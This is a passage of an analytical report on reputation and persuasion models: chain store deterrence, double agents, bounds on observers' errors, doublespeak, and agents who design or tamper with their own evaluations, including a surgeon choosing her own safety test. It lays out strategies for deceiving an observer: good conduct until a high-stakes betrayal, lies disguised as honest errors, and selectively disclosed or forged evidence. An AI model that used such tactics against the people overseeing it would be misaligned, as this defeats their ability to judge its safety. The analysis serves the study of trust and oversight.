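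### An imitator can be good company

The entrants would be better off if they could all learn the incumbent's type, but not every observer would benefit from learning an agent's type. *Reputation Pays* (Salonen and Wiberg, 1987) describes a board that fills a post in each of five periods. A dull candidate is worth 0.5 per period. An able one is worth 1 if he follows the board's preferred policy and 0 if he follows the opposite one. The able candidate shares the board's views with probability 1/3. Otherwise he prefers the opposite policy, though he wants the job even more. For a single period the board would choose the dull candidate, because the able one's expected value is only 1/3.

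Over five periods, the board hires the able candidate, and for the first three he follows its policy whatever his own views. If he holds the opposite views, he still follows it half the time in the fourth period, and in the fifth, if he has the post, he does as he likes. The board can expect a total payoff of 4.17, compared with 2.5 from the dull candidate. If it could learn the able candidate's views in advance, it would expect only 3.33, because it would reject him two times in three and lose several periods in which he would have followed its policy. Salonen and Wiberg remark that the board should be very happy not to know his views.

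This board has little to fear from the final period, because the worst he can do then is waste it. If the last decision mattered five times as much as the others, the board's position would be more like the general's.

### When honest agents make mistakes

In Sobel's model, a false report exposes an enemy because a friend never makes one. Real advisers are often wrong even when they mean well. Benabou and Laroque (1992), in *Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets*, extend the model to company insiders and market gurus whose private information is unreliable. They can make a misleading announcement and trade at the price it produces. When the announcement turns out to be wrong, the public can't tell whether it was a lie or an honest mistake. Benabou and Laroque conclude that an opportunist can manipulate prices repeatedly without ever being fully found out.

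A simple example shows how much difference the mistakes make. Suppose an informant has a 90% reputation for loyalty, and the general knows that double agents' reports are right half the time, whatever the state of their reputations. (In equilibrium they would adjust, so this is only a rough guide to the full model.)

| How often loyal informants are wrong | Reputation after one false report | True reports needed to get back to 90% | Share of his army the general sends where she points, at 90% |
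|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | Impossible | 95% |
| 1% | 15% | 6 | 94% |
| 10% | 64% | 3 | 86% |
| 30% | 84% | 2 | 68% |

If loyal informants are wrong one time in ten, a double agent who lies loses only part of her reputation and can win it back with three true reports. But as the last column shows, the more often loyal informants are wrong, the less the general relies on anyone's report, and the less each lie achieves. A moderate error rate suits her best, because it is high enough for her lies to pass as honest mistakes but low enough that the general still acts on her reports.

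She also does better by lying rarely. Suppose loyal informants are right 90% of the time. If a double agent is right half the time, her reputation falls below even odds after five or six reports on average, by which time she has given about two more false reports than a loyal informant would have. If she is right 80% of the time, the same fall takes about 55 reports, and she gives five or six extra false ones. Her reputation still tends to fall, because even a small excess of errors eventually becomes noticeable.

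*The Confidence Game* (2026) applies reputation models to people who delegate tasks to AI systems. Its agents differ in both honesty and ability, so a failure may come from low ability rather than dishonesty. The observer therefore has to estimate how capable an honest agent would be before she can tell what a failure implies about honesty.

### Which part of the prior matters

In all of these models, the agent's power to mislead depends on the probability the observer assigns to the type the agent is imitating, whether that is a loyal informant, an incumbent that always fights, or an able candidate who shares the board's views. If the agent gains only by betrayal, that probability is more valuable to it when the final stake is high. If it gains by being taken for the other type, a long horizon has the same effect. Mailath and Samuelson (2013), in *Reputations in Repeated Games*, survey the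 general theory, in which even a very small prior on a committed type can have a large effect if the agent is patient enough.

This complicates the earlier finding that a diffuse prior protects an observer. When a client was unsure how much advisers exaggerate, the extra types in his prior gave him a reason to attribute a surprising report to bias. In the chain store game, the extra type is one the incumbent wants to be mistaken for, and the only entrants it can't deter are those certain that it is weak. Spreading a prior over more types can therefore help or hurt the observer, depending on which types are added.

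Entrants may stay out even when they all know that the incumbent is weak, if each is unsure whether the others know. Kreps and Wilson credit this point to Paul Milgrom. A weak incumbent would then fight one entrant to deter the others. So the incumbent can be protected by doubts about other people's beliefs, which an observer can't remove by investigating the agent.

The models make strong assumptions about the players, who must all agree on the possible types and the prior, and work out how each type would behave. The players also need some agreement about how to interpret unexpected moves. Kreps and Wilson give an example with two rounds left and an incumbent that is probably strong. Even a strong incumbent gives way at first, because the last entrant would take a fight as a sign of weakness. Kreps and Wilson rule this out as not very sensible, and their uniqueness result depends on doing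 so.

The assumption that observers reason perfectly matters most when an agent behaves well until the stakes are high. Suppose the general has a prior of 0.8 that his informant is loyal, and holds four minor meetings before one that matters five times as much. In equilibrium, every double agent tells the truth at all four, so he should still be 80% sure of her loyalty when the important report arrives. If he assumes instead that double agents lie at random half the time, four true reports raise his confidence to 98%, and he sends 99% of his army where she tells him to. If she then lies, he loses 4.9 instead of 3.2. He started with the right prior and applied Bayes' rule correctly throughout, but he was wrong about how a disloyal informant behaves.

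## How much evidence it takes to overturn a prior

An observer who misjudges how an agent behaves, as the general did when he assumed that double agents lie at random, won't keep being surprised for ever if he gives some weight to the agent's real strategy. The total of his forecasting errors has an upper limit that depends only on that weight.

Fudenberg and Levine proved the original result in *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player* (1989) and extended it to noisy observation in 1992. In 2011 Olivier Gossner found a shorter proof, which Mailath and Samuelson present in their survey.

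### A ceiling on surprise

Suppose an informant always tells the truth, and the general initially thinks there is a 1% chance she is loyal. As before, a true report divides her reputation by the probability he gave it. If that probability was one-half or less, her reputation at least doubles, whatever he thinks double agents do. Six doublings take it from 1% to 64%, and a seventh would take it past 100%, so he can give the truth a probability of one-half or less in at most six meetings. Wolitzky (2024), in *Reputation Effects in Repeated Games*, proves that, in general, if μ is the prior weight on the loyal type, there are at most log μ / log *q* meetings at which the observer gives the truth a probability below *q*.

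When reports are noisy, a loyal informant's reputation can fall as well as rise, so counting doublings no longer works. Gossner's proof measures the error of a forecast by its relative entropy. If the true probabilities of the possible signals are *p*(*x*) and the observer's are *q*(*x*), the error is

*d*(*p*‖*q*) = Σ *p*(*x*) log [*p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*)]

With natural logarithms, the error is measured in nats. It is zero if the forecast is exactly right. If the informant is certain to tell the truth and the general gives that a 50% chance, the general's error is log 2, or 0.69 nats. If he gives it a 90% chance, his error is 0.11 nats.

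Now take a whole sequence of signals. Let *P̂* be its probability if the agent behaves like the committed type, and *P* the probability that the observer gives it. Since he puts weight μ on the committed type,

*P* = μ*P̂* + (1 − μ)*P̃*

where *P̃* is his forecast for all the other types together. The last term can't be negative, so *P* is at least μ*P̂*, and log(*P̂*/*P*) is at most log(1/μ). This holds for every sequence, so it also holds for the average, which is the relative entropy. Relative entropy also obeys a chain rule, by which the error on a whole sequence equals the sum of the expected errors on each signal in turn. Therefore

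total expected error over all periods ≤ log(1/μ)

however long the relationship lasts. The last two columns below assume that the observer sees conduct perfectly.

| Prior weight on the committed type (μ) | Ceiling on total error, in nats | Most periods in which he gives its action a chance of 50% or less | Most periods at 90% or less |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.3 | 3 | 21 |
| 1% | 4.6 | 6 | 43 |
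| One in a million | 13.8 | 19 | 131 |

A prior of one in a million is ten thousand times smaller than a prior of 1%, but the ceiling is only three times as high because it depends on the logarithm of the prior. The same logarithm explains why, in the chain store game, making entrants ten times as sure that the incumbent was weak opened so few extra towns to entry.

The proof doesn't depend on the rest of the prior, so the observer may give significant weight to what Mailath and Samuelson call "quite crazy types" without affecting the result. The observer and the agent also don't have to agree on what a strategic type would do. This makes the result much more robust than the exact predictions for the chain store.

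### What a tiny prior is worth to the agent

Mailath and Samuelson apply the bound to a firm that sells to a new customer in each period. The customer wants a customised product if she thinks the firm is more likely than not to work hard, and a standard one otherwise. If the firm works hard, it earns 2 from a customised sale and nothing from a standard one. If it shirks, it earns 3 from a customised sale and 1 from a standard one. In a single period the firm would shirk, and because the customer would expect this and choose the standard product, it would earn 1.

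Suppose customers think there is a 1% chance that a firm is the kind that always works hard. A strategic firm can imitate that kind. If it does, customers will doubt it and buy the standard product in at most six periods, and it will earn 2 in each of the others. The table, calculated for this report, shows the average payoff the strategic firm can be sure of when later periods are discounted.

| Value of the next period relative to this one | Guaranteed payoff, prior of 1% | Guaranteed payoff, prior of one in a million |
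|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.06 | 0.27 |
| 0.99 | 1.88 | 1.65 |
| 0.999 | 1.99 | 1.96 |

A guaranteed payoff below 1 is uninformative, because the firm can get 1 by shirking. But a patient firm that starts with almost no trust can earn it while giving up little of its payoff. Levine and Fudenberg proved that, as the firm's patience grows, its payoff in every Nash equilibrium is at least close to what it would get if it could publicly commit to its favourite action. Dalkıran and Yüksel (2016), in *Perfect Bayesian Equilibria in Sequential Reputation Games*, derive a stronger guarantee for a given degree of patience, in games where the agent moves first and knows everything the observers know.

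Wolitzky adds that a firm that always works hard convinces customers that it will work hard next time, but not necessarily that it is committed to hard work. The double agents who told the truth at every minor meeting were in the same position.

### What it is worth to the observer

The bound also protects the observer. If μ is now the weight he gives to the agent's actual strategy, even a treacherous one, his errors can't total more than log(1/μ).

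The bound limits an observer's total error but does not account for what is at stake when the error occurs. Suppose a general is 80% sure that his informant is loyal, and he knows that a double agent would tell the truth at four minor meetings and lie at the fifth, important one. If she is a double agent, his errors total log 5, or 1.6 nats, all at the fifth meeting.

His colleague, who mistakenly thinks that double agents lie at random half the time, has a higher ceiling on his total error. Random lying produces four truths followed by a lie only once in 32 sequences, so he gives this pattern a probability of 0.2/32, and his errors total 5.1 nats. Nearly all of that error also comes at the fifth meeting.

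An observer who doesn't know which strategy to expect can spread his weight over several. If he gives equal weight to *N* strategies and one of them is right, his errors total at most log *N*, which is 2.3 nats for ten strategies and 6.9 for a thousand. By this measure, a diffuse prior adds little error. Doubling the number of strategies raises this maximum by 0.69 nats, the error of one forecast at even odds.

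A prior that allows for betrayal may still fail the general at the worst moment. Suppose he gives an 80% probability to the agent being loyal and divides the other 20% equally among ten possible dates of betrayal. If the agent lies at the tenth meeting, the general's prediction errors total only 3.9 nats. But after nine true reports he is 98% sure that the tenth is true, so he sends 98% of his army to the wrong pass.

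The list of strategies can also grow too long to be useful. Twenty reports can be true or false in about a million different patterns. If the general gives all the patterns equal weight, his ceiling is 13.9 nats, which is exactly what he would incur by giving every report a 50% chance of being true. His prior does give every report that chance, because however many reports have been true so far, the next one is true in half of the remaining patterns, so he never learns anything from the informant's record.

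### Conduct that nobody sees

In another of Mailath and Samuelson's examples, the customer first decides whether to buy, and the firm chooses its effort only if she does. If it works hard, each side gains 1. If it shirks, the firm gains 2 and the customer loses 1. Even if customers think the firm might be one that always works hard, there is an equilibrium in which nobody ever buys and the firm earns nothing. The customers expect the firm to shirk, and since they don't buy, they never see evidence against that expectation. Levine and Fudenberg therefore modify their theorem for games in which an observer can't tell some of the agent's strategies apart.

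The same gap weakens the observer's protection, because even very bad conduct by an agent adds nothing to his forecast errors if it occurs in a situation he never observes.

Wolitzky describes a subtler version, in which the observer is also there for the long run. The observer may suspect that the agent will behave well until he trusts it and then turn on him. No amount of good conduct can refute this suspicion, because a trustworthy agent and a treacherous one would have behaved identically so far. So he may never trust the agent, even if it deserves it. Noise can help if misleading signals sometimes lead the two parties into situations they would otherwise have avoided, because the observer then sees how the agent behaves in them.

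### Noise wears a false reputation down

Noise usually makes trust slower to build. Suppose customers see only whether the product gets a good review, not how hard the firm works. Even if the firm always works hard, customers may in some periods think it is at least 50% likely to be shirking. The table shows an upper bound on the expected number of such periods for a prior of 1%.

| Chance of a good review after hard work | Chance after shirking | Ceiling on doubtful periods |
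|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 6 |
| 90% | 10% | 12 |
| 67% | 33% | 81 |
| 55% | 45% | 919 |

A very patient firm can bear even 919 doubtful periods, but it can't keep a false reputation forever. Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2004), in *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations*, study reputations for conduct, such as hard work, that a strategic agent would abandon if only the current period mattered. They prove that observers almost surely learn in the end that a strategic agent is strategic, provided that noise could produce any signal after any action and the signals are informative enough.

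If customers were certain that even a strategic firm would work hard this period, they would learn nothing about its type from a bad review. Its reputation wouldn't suffer, so it might as well shirk. In equilibrium, it must therefore shirk some of the time, and customers slowly learn its type from the reviews. Cripps and colleagues show that this result depends on noise. If customers could see effort directly, a single lapse would expose the firm, and the fear of exposure could keep it working hard forever.

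This is consistent with the guarantee of a high payoff because the two results concern different dates. A firm's discounted payoff depends mostly on its early periods, while its reputation may not vanish until much later. Mailath and Samuelson give an example with the 67% and 33% reviews above, where a firm that everyone knew to be strategic would earn 1. If customers think the firm may be committed and it is patient enough, it can expect at the start to earn at least 1.75. In one equilibrium, though, it is almost certain to eventually shirk in every period, with customers always buying the standard product. Customers are no longer deceived by then, but the firm has already earned most of its profit.

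Overturning a prior can also take a long time. Suppose loyal informants are right 90% of the time, and an observer starts out 90% sure that a double agent is loyal. If she is right 80% of the time, the observer's confidence falls to even odds after about 55 reports, by which point she has given five or six more false reports than a loyal informant would. By the same calculation, if she is right 89% of the time, this takes about 4,000 reports and she gives about 40 extra false ones. Smaller deviations are so much harder to detect that they allow more lies in total.

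People do seem to keep reputations for a long time, so theorists have looked for what might sustain them. Wolitzky reports two answers. Ekmekci, Gossner and Wilson assume a small chance ρ in each period that a new agent, drawn from the original prior, takes over. The observer's weight on the committed type then never falls far below ρμ. If ρ is one in a thousand and μ is 1%, the ceiling on further errors is 11.5 nats at any date, so even an agent with a ruined record can win back trust. Liu and Skrzypacz assume that observers see only the last few periods. The agent exploits them as soon as its visible record is clean. Trust then collapses and gradually recovers until the agent exploits them again.

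Evidence about the agent's type from some other source works against a false reputation. Mailath and Samuelson add an independent clue in each period that correctly indicates whether the firm is strategic with probability 1 − *a*. Customers again see effort directly. If a strategic firm always works hard, the ceiling on their errors after *t* periods becomes

log(1/μ) + *t*(1 − 2*a*) log[(1 − *a*)/*a*]

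The second term keeps growing. The clues lead customers back to expecting the firm to shirk, so its hard work can surprise them repeatedly. A very patient firm's guaranteed payoff falls from 2 to 1.77 when the clues are right 60% of the time, and to 1.02 when they are right 70% of the time. Above about 78%, working hard no longer guarantees the firm any payoff.

That result covers only the guarantee, and the firm might still do better. *Entry Deterrence with Public Signals* (Dilmé and Kolb, 2026) works out what actually happens to the chain store when such clues arrive. An incumbent with a poor reputation can still deter entry over a long horizon, but only if a fight costs it less than a certain limit. That limit stays finite even for an incumbent of unlimited patience, whereas without outside news a patient enough incumbent could deter entry whatever a fight cost.

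### Expecting the impossible from an honest agent

An observer may also be wrong about what good conduct looks like. *The fragility of reputation effects* (Vong, 2026) describes a firm that gets a good review with probability *p* if it works hard and *q* if it shirks. Customers know these probabilities for strategic firms, but they believe that a firm committed to hard work would get good reviews with probability *p* + ε, perhaps because they imagine it has exceptional quality control. No firm can meet this standard, since even one that always works hard gets good reviews only with probability *p*.

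Vong concludes that the reputation effect then disappears, however small ε is. A very patient firm would earn no more than its payoff when everyone knows it is strategic, which is the larger of 1 and 2 − (1 − *p*)/(*p* − *q*). With reviews of 67% and 33%, its payoff would drop from about 2 to about 1. Vong argues that reviews always fit the strategic firm's real behaviour better than they fit the imaginary committed firm, so the firm's reputation shrinks exponentially.

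The reputation shrinks, but for small ε the conclusion about payoffs appears to be wrong because it conflicts with the ceiling on errors. Suppose customers expect 68% good reviews from a committed firm, and the strategic firm works hard in every period, which yields 67% good reviews. By the same reasoning as with the outside clues, the customers' total error after *t* periods is at most log(1/μ) + 0.0004*t*. They buy the standard product only when they expect good reviews half the time or less, and each such forecast has an error of at least 0.057. In the long run, they can therefore buy it in at most 0.7% of periods. The firm can secure 1.99 by working hard, so no equilibrium can give it less.

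The table extends this original calculation to higher standards.

| Good reviews that customers expect from a committed firm | Payoff a very patient firm can secure by always working hard |
|---|---|
| 67% (correct) | 2.00 |
| 68% | 1.99 |
| 70% | 1.91 |
| 75% | 1.39 |
| 80% | 0.28 |

Vong is right that the possibility of commitment loses its force if nobody can produce the evidence that observers expect from it, but the loss is gradual. It is small when the standard is just out of reach. Once the standard reaches about 77%, hard work no longer guarantees the firm more than the payoff of 1 it could get by shirking. In the extreme case, where an observer thinks that a committed firm never gets a bad review, the first bad review permanently destroys the firm's reputation, even if the firm really is committed.

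Vong also covers standards that are wrong but achievable. Suppose the committed firm works hard 60% of the time, and customers credit it with a slightly better record than that much effort would produce. A strategic firm can match this record by working hard a little more often, and it then benefits from a reputation for doing so.

Observers may also not know which signals indicate good conduct. As Vong explains, the same signal may indicate good behaviour in one state of the world and bad behaviour in another. Deb and Ishii (2025), in *Reputation building under uncertain monitoring*, construct examples in which the agent knows how to read the signals but the observers don't. The agent may then get much less than its commitment payoff, even though observers think it might be committed.

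### When endless messages settle nothing

The general always learned which pass the enemy had used, but an observer often has to act before he can check anything. Even an unlimited supply of messages may then not be enough to overturn his prior. *Bayesian Doublespeak* (Cheng and Hsiaw, 2023) models a sender who receives a long series of private clues about whether the state is 0 or 1, each 75% accurate, and sends a message after each. A good sender passes the clues on, while a malevolent one, who wants observers to be wrong, reverses them.

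Suppose 75% of the messages are "1". Either the state is 1 and the sender is good, or the state is 0 and she is malevolent. Both would produce exactly this record, so further messages can't separate them. If λ is the prior probability that she is good and ω the prior probability that the state is 1, the observer ends up with

probability of state 1 = λω / [λω + (1 − λ)(1 − ω)]

| Prior that the sender is good | Prior that the state is 1 | Final belief in state 1 if 75% of messages are "1" | Final belief in state 1 if 25% are "1" |
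|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 50% | 80% | 20% |
| 20% | 50% | 20% | 80% |
| 60% | 90% | 93% | 86% |

The first observer follows the messages, the second does the opposite of what they suggest, and the third acts on his original opinion either way. All three have seen the same evidence and used Bayes' rule correctly.

This is consistent with the ceiling on errors, because all three soon forecast the messages almost perfectly. If about three in four messages have been "1" so far, they know that about three in four of the next hundred will be too. But they don't know what the pattern means, and they can't learn that from any forecast of the messages.

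A sender who simply wants everyone to believe in state 1 can use a different trick. She ignores her clues and sends "1" at random 75% of the time, which is the record a good sender would produce in state 1. An observer who sees it ends up with

probability of state 1 = ω / (1 − λ + λω)

With λ at 80% and ω at 50%, this is 83%. The client reached the same figure after one recommendation from an adviser who might be tied, so an endless series of noisy messages leaves this observer no more certain than the client was.

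Cheng and Hsiaw call such strategies doublespeak. They show that doublespeak equilibria exist whenever observers are unsure whether the sender is good. If observers know that she is not good, no message can inform or mislead them. Doublespeak therefore requires some prior trust, as the double agent's lies did.

Several apparent remedies have limited effect. If observers can pay to learn the true state, only those who are still unsure will do so, and a bad sender still gains by misleading the confident ones. Concern for their reputation after the truth comes out makes some bad senders honest but leads others to say nothing informative. A policymaker may even prefer to allow one message instead of an unlimited number. A malevolent sender's private clue is wrong a quarter of the time, and when she reverses a wrong clue, she tells the truth by accident. Over many messages these accidents average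 out, so she can convey the wrong state reliably.

Hearing from a second sender helps more than hearing further from the first. Cheng and Hsiaw show that doublespeak can survive with two senders, but it becomes less effective. Imagine a patient who thinks that a drug has an even chance of being worth taking and that one doctor in five is paid to promote it. If one doctor gives a favourable account, however long, the patient can be at most 83% sure that the drug is worth taking. If a second doctor independently does the same, the limit rises to 96%, because the drug would be worthless only if the manufacturer had paid both. If the same company pays either all the doctors in the practice or none of them, the second opinion leaves the patient at 83%.

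## When the agent chooses what evidence the observer sees

The agents discussed so far already had information and chose what to say about it. Often an agent also decides what evidence to produce. A drug company designs its own trials, and a school sets the exams used to assess its pupils. In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) asked how far such an agent can influence an observer who knows exactly what the agent is doing.

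### The prosecutor's investigation

In their example, a prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge wants the right verdict, and convicts if she thinks guilt is at least as likely as innocence. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor decides which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to order, but he must by law report everything he finds.

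If the prosecutor investigates nothing, the judge acquits everybody. If he uncovers the whole truth every time, she convicts the 30% who are guilty. He gets the most convictions from an investigation that, out of 100 defendants, incriminates all 30 who are guilty and 30 of the 70 who are innocent. An incriminated defendant is then guilty with probability one-half, which is just enough for the judge to convict, so she convicts 60 people although she knows that only 30 are guilty.

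She isn't making a mistake. She is right 70% of the time with the investigation, the same as if she acquitted everyone. The evidence doesn't improve her accuracy because the prosecutor has made it as weak as it can be while still getting a conviction. He gains from the investigation because he has to report whatever it finds. Talk alone would help him no more than it helped the adviser whom the client knew to be tied.

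Bayes' rule restricts him in only one way. As with the client and the fund, the judge's possible beliefs afterwards must average to her prior:

0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3

Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that for any set of beliefs that meets this condition, there is an investigation that produces it. The prosecutor can therefore choose the beliefs first and then work out which witnesses and tests will produce them.

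This lets us find the best investigation by graphing the agent's payoff against the observer's belief. The prosecutor's payoff is 0 for beliefs below 0.5 and 1 for beliefs of 0.5 or higher. If an investigation leads to one of two beliefs, his average payoff is the height, at the prior, of the straight line joining the graph's points at those beliefs. His best payoff is therefore the height, at the prior, of the lowest concave curve that never dips below the graph, like a string stretched over it. For the prosecutor, this curve rises in a straight line from 0 at a belief of 0 to 1 at a belief of 0.5, then stays flat, so its height at the prior of 0.3 is 0.6. If an agent's graph is already concave, the curve matches the graph and the agent does best to reveal nothing. If the graph is convex, the curve is a straight line between the graph's endpoints and the agent does best to reveal everything.

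### When the agent's own safety is in doubt

The model also applies when the unknown is a fact about the agent. For example, a newly trained surgeon asks a hospital to let her operate alone, and neither she nor the hospital knows yet whether she is safe. She chooses the operations on which the hospital will judge her, and so how hard the test is. Let *p* be the hospital's prior probability that she is safe and *t* its acceptance threshold. The calculations for this example are this report's own.

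If *p* is at least *t*, the hospital would approve her without a test, so she offers none. If *p* is below *t*, she picks a test that a safe surgeon always passes and an unsafe one passes with probability

*p*(1 − *t*) / [*t*(1 − *p*)]

A pass then raises the hospital's belief to exactly *t*. The hospital approves a share *p*/*t* of such surgeons, and a fraction 1 − *t* of those it approves are unsafe. So, as a share of all surgeons,

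unsafe approvals = *p*(1 − *t*)/*t* when *p* is below *t*, and 1 − *p* otherwise

A test that revealed everything would lead to no unsafe approvals, so this share measures her room to mislead.

| Prior that the surgeon is safe (*p*) | Unsafe approvals, threshold 0.5 | Unsafe approvals, threshold 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10% | 1.1% |
| 0.3 | 30% | 3.3% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 5.6% |
| 0.7 | 30% | 7.8% |
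| 0.9 | 10% | 10% |

Both columns peak where the prior equals the threshold. As *p* approaches *t* from below, the hospital needs less persuading, so the test gets easier to pass. Above *t* there is no test, and a higher prior only means that fewer surgeons are unsafe. The hospital is therefore worst off when its prior is just high enough for it to approve without a test.

If the hospital starts with a 30% belief that a surgeon is safe, raising its approval threshold from 50% to 90% cuts the share of all surgeons who are unsafe but approved from 30% to 3.3%, and every safe surgeon is still approved. The share falls because the surgeon responds to the higher threshold by choosing a harder test, which an unsafe surgeon passes one time in 21 instead of three times in seven. This works only if a hard enough test exists. If 5% of unsafe surgeons pass even the best available test, a pass raises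 the hospital's belief that the surgeon is safe to just under 90%, and the stricter hospital approves nobody.

Now suppose the hospital's prior is wrong. The surgeon designs her test for the prior the hospital holds, but the true share of safe surgeons determines how many unsafe ones take it. At a threshold of 0.5, if the hospital believes that 30% are safe and only 10% are, unsafe approvals come to 39% of all surgeons instead of the 10% that a correct prior would allow. If 30% are safe and the hospital believes that only 20% are, unsafe approvals come to 17.5% instead of 30%, and every safe surgeon is still approved. A hospital that is somewhat too pessimistic therefore does better than one that is right, because the surgeon responds to its doubt with better evidence. The general who doubted a mostly loyal informant only lost by it, because his doubts did not improve her reports.

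Little changes if the surgeon privately knows whether she is safe. A safe surgeon is certain to pass, so she doesn't need a harder test, and an unsafe surgeon would give herself away by asking for an easier one. The same test can still be chosen in equilibrium, but so can harder ones.

### When someone can tamper with the result

The discussion so far assumes that nobody can alter or hide a result once it comes in. Kamenica and Gentzkow give examples of rules that come close to ensuring this. The US Supreme Court's ruling in *Brady v. Maryland* requires prosecutors to disclose evidence that favours the accused, and leading medical journals accept only trials that were registered publicly before they enrolled anyone. Kamenica and Gentzkow also prove that looser rules would not help the agent, because for a given shared prior, no form of communication can bring it a higher payoff than persuasion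 under this assumption.

*Persuasion via Weak Institutions* (Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin, 2022) loosens the assumption by degrees. In its model, a report is genuine with some probability, called its credibility. Otherwise the agent learns the truth and replaces the report with any message it likes, and the observer can't tell which has happened.

If the surgeon could do this, a substituted report would always be a pass. With the same prior of 0.3 and threshold of 0.5, a pass convinces the hospital only if at most three in seven unsafe surgeons get one. Even with a perfect genuine test, that requires a credibility of at least 4/7, or 57%. Above this level, she compensates for the substitutions by making the genuine test harder, and the hospital approves 60% of such surgeons, as before. Just below it, the hospital approves nobody. With a threshold of 0.9, approvals fall to zero below a credibility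 of 95%.

Lipnowski and colleagues prove that such a collapse occurs at some prior and some level of credibility unless the agent would get its best outcome even from an observer who knew the truth. It rarely happens just below full credibility, so a fully trusted agent that loses a very small amount of trust usually keeps most of its payoff from persuasion.

In the surgeon's case the hospital gains nothing at any level of credibility, but an observer with more than two options can gain from mistrust. In the main example of Lipnowski and colleagues, a country's leader wants a firm to invest as much as possible and orders a report from the central bank. The economy is equally likely to be good or bad. A large investment, which counts as 2, earns the firm 1 in a good economy and loses 1 in a bad one. A small investment, which counts as 1, earns 3/4 in a good economy and loses 1/4 in a bad one.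 The firm therefore makes the large investment if it is at least 75% sure that the economy is good, invests nothing below 25%, and makes the small investment in between. The table's values come from their formulas.

| Credibility of the central bank | Average investment | Firm's average profit |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.5 | 0.25 |
| 75% | 1.5 | 0.25 |
| 70% | 1.4 | 0.30 |
| 67% (exactly two-thirds) | 1.33 | 0.33 |
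| Below two-thirds | 1 | 0.25 |

A fully credible bank issues good news that leaves the firm 75% sure the economy is good, and bad news that leaves it 25% sure. The bad news is vague enough that the firm still makes the small investment. Once credibility drops below 75%, the leader has to make the genuine report identify bad economies more clearly, or good news will no longer convince the firm. At two-thirds, the genuine report reveals everything. Below that, no report can secure a large investment, and the leader does just as well by publishing nothing.

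The firm gains from mistrust because the leader's bad news had left out information the firm could use. A failure on the surgeon's test leaves nothing hidden, since only an unsafe surgeon can fail it.

Sometimes an observer can see how many of each result an agent gives out, but not how the agent assigns them. Many universities, for example, publish how many students get each grade. Lin and Liu (2022), in *Credible Persuasion*, call a policy credible if the agent couldn't gain by swapping results while keeping the totals the same. Their example uses the same numbers as the prosecutor's, with a used-car dealer who has 30 good cars and 70 bad ones. If buyers could trust him to follow it, his best policy would be to pass all the good cars and 30 of the bad. But he would rather keep a good car than a bad one, so he would gain by failing all 30 good cars and passing 60 bad ones, which keeps the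 pass rate at 60%. Buyers foresee this, so he sells nothing.

A school with 30 able students and 70 weak ones can keep the same promise, because it gains more from placing an able student than a weak one, so a swap would hurt it. If the agent's payoff doesn't depend on the truth, the agent gains nothing from a swap, and Lin and Liu show that every policy is then credible. A college that cared only about how many of its surgeons the hospital approved would therefore need no further commitment, as long as the hospital could see its overall pass rate.

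An agent may also be able to hide results but not forge them. In *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (Arieli and Stewart, 2026), the agent can run several trials in private and disclose only those it likes, and the observer doesn't know how many it ran. Under fairly general conditions, the agent can still earn the full persuasion payoff.

In their example, a product is equally likely to be good or bad, and a customer adopts it if she is at least 75% sure that it is good. The company can run a random number of trials, ten on average. It designs a trial that a good product always passes and a bad one passes only 4.8% of the time, runs it as often as it can, and shows the customer one success if it has any. With so many attempts, a bad product yields at least one success a third of the time. A customer who allows for this is exactly 75% sure after seeing a success, so she adopts. The company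 makes a sale two times in three, the same as if it had committed to a single public trial. A customer who forgot about the unreported trials would also adopt here, but she would wrongly be 95% sure that the product is good.

The result holds for any agent whose payoff doesn't depend on the truth, as long as it can always run at least one trial. So an observer who can't tell what the agent has left out is no harder to persuade than one who can. Forged results are a greater threat to the agent's influence than omitted ones, because past a certain point they make even a perfect test unconvincing.

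### A reputation in place of a commitment

An agent that can't commit in advance to how it will advise can sometimes do as well as if it could, provided it advises many observers in turn. In Pei's *Repeated Communication with Private Lying Cost* (2020), each observer sees all the past advice and outcomes. The agent gains 1 whenever an observer takes the action the agent wants, which is right for the observer only 30% of the time. Giving false advice causes the agent discomfort that lowers its payoff by *c*, an amount only the agent knows.

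If observers knew *c*, and it was less than 1, the agent could earn at most 0.3 per period, which is what it would get by always telling the truth. If they are unsure, a patient agent that feels no discomfort at all can earn up to

0.3 × [1 + *c*₁ / (0.6 + 0.4*c*₁)]

where *c*₁ is the highest cost that observers consider possible. This comes to 0.35 if *c*₁ is 0.1, to 0.49 if it is 0.5, and to 0.58 if it is 0.9. As *c*₁ approaches 1, the payoff approaches the prosecutor's 0.6.

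The formula doesn't include the probability that observers assign to the most scrupulous type. As with the chain store, a tiny probability is enough if the agent is patient. In the equilibrium that Pei constructs, even the most scrupulous type sometimes lies. A less scrupulous agent that has damaged its reputation with a lie can therefore repair it with a run of honest advice and then lie again.

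Adding a more honest type to the prior can also lower the agent's payoff. Pei calls a type ethical if it loses more by lying than it gains. When observers think a very ethical type is possible, mildly ethical types can do well by imitating it, so they can't lie as often as before. With fewer lies to hide its own among, an unscrupulous agent may earn less than if observers had never considered the very ethical type. Pei reports a contrasting result by Mathevet, Pearce and Stacchetti. If observers give any weight to a type committed to the best persuasion policy, a patient agent can get the full persuasion payoff by imitating that type.

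### When the agent and the observer disagree from the start

The prosecutor and the judge agreed that 30% of defendants are guilty. *Bayesian Persuasion with Heterogeneous Priors* (Alonso and Câmara, 2016) covers agents and observers who know that their priors differ. In one example, a politician wants a bureaucrat to put as much effort as possible into a project, and the bureaucrat's effort equals the benefit he expects from it. If the two shared a prior, no pilot study could raise the bureaucrat's average effort, because his beliefs, averaged over the study's possible results, would equal his prior.

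The benefit may be 1, 1.5 or 2. The politician gives these values probabilities of 85%, 10% and 5%, so she expects 1.1. The bureaucrat gives them 10%, 40% and 50%, so he expects 1.7, and his effort equals the benefit he expects. The politician wants that effort to be high. If she ordered a study that revealed the exact benefit, she would expect his effort to average 1.1. But she can order one that shows only whether the benefit is 1.5. If it is, his effort drops to 1.5. If it isn't, his effort rises to 1.83, because he thinks 2 is much more likely than 1. He gives the second result a 60% chance, but she gives it 90%, so she expects his effort to average 1.8, which is more than the 1.7 he would put in without a study.

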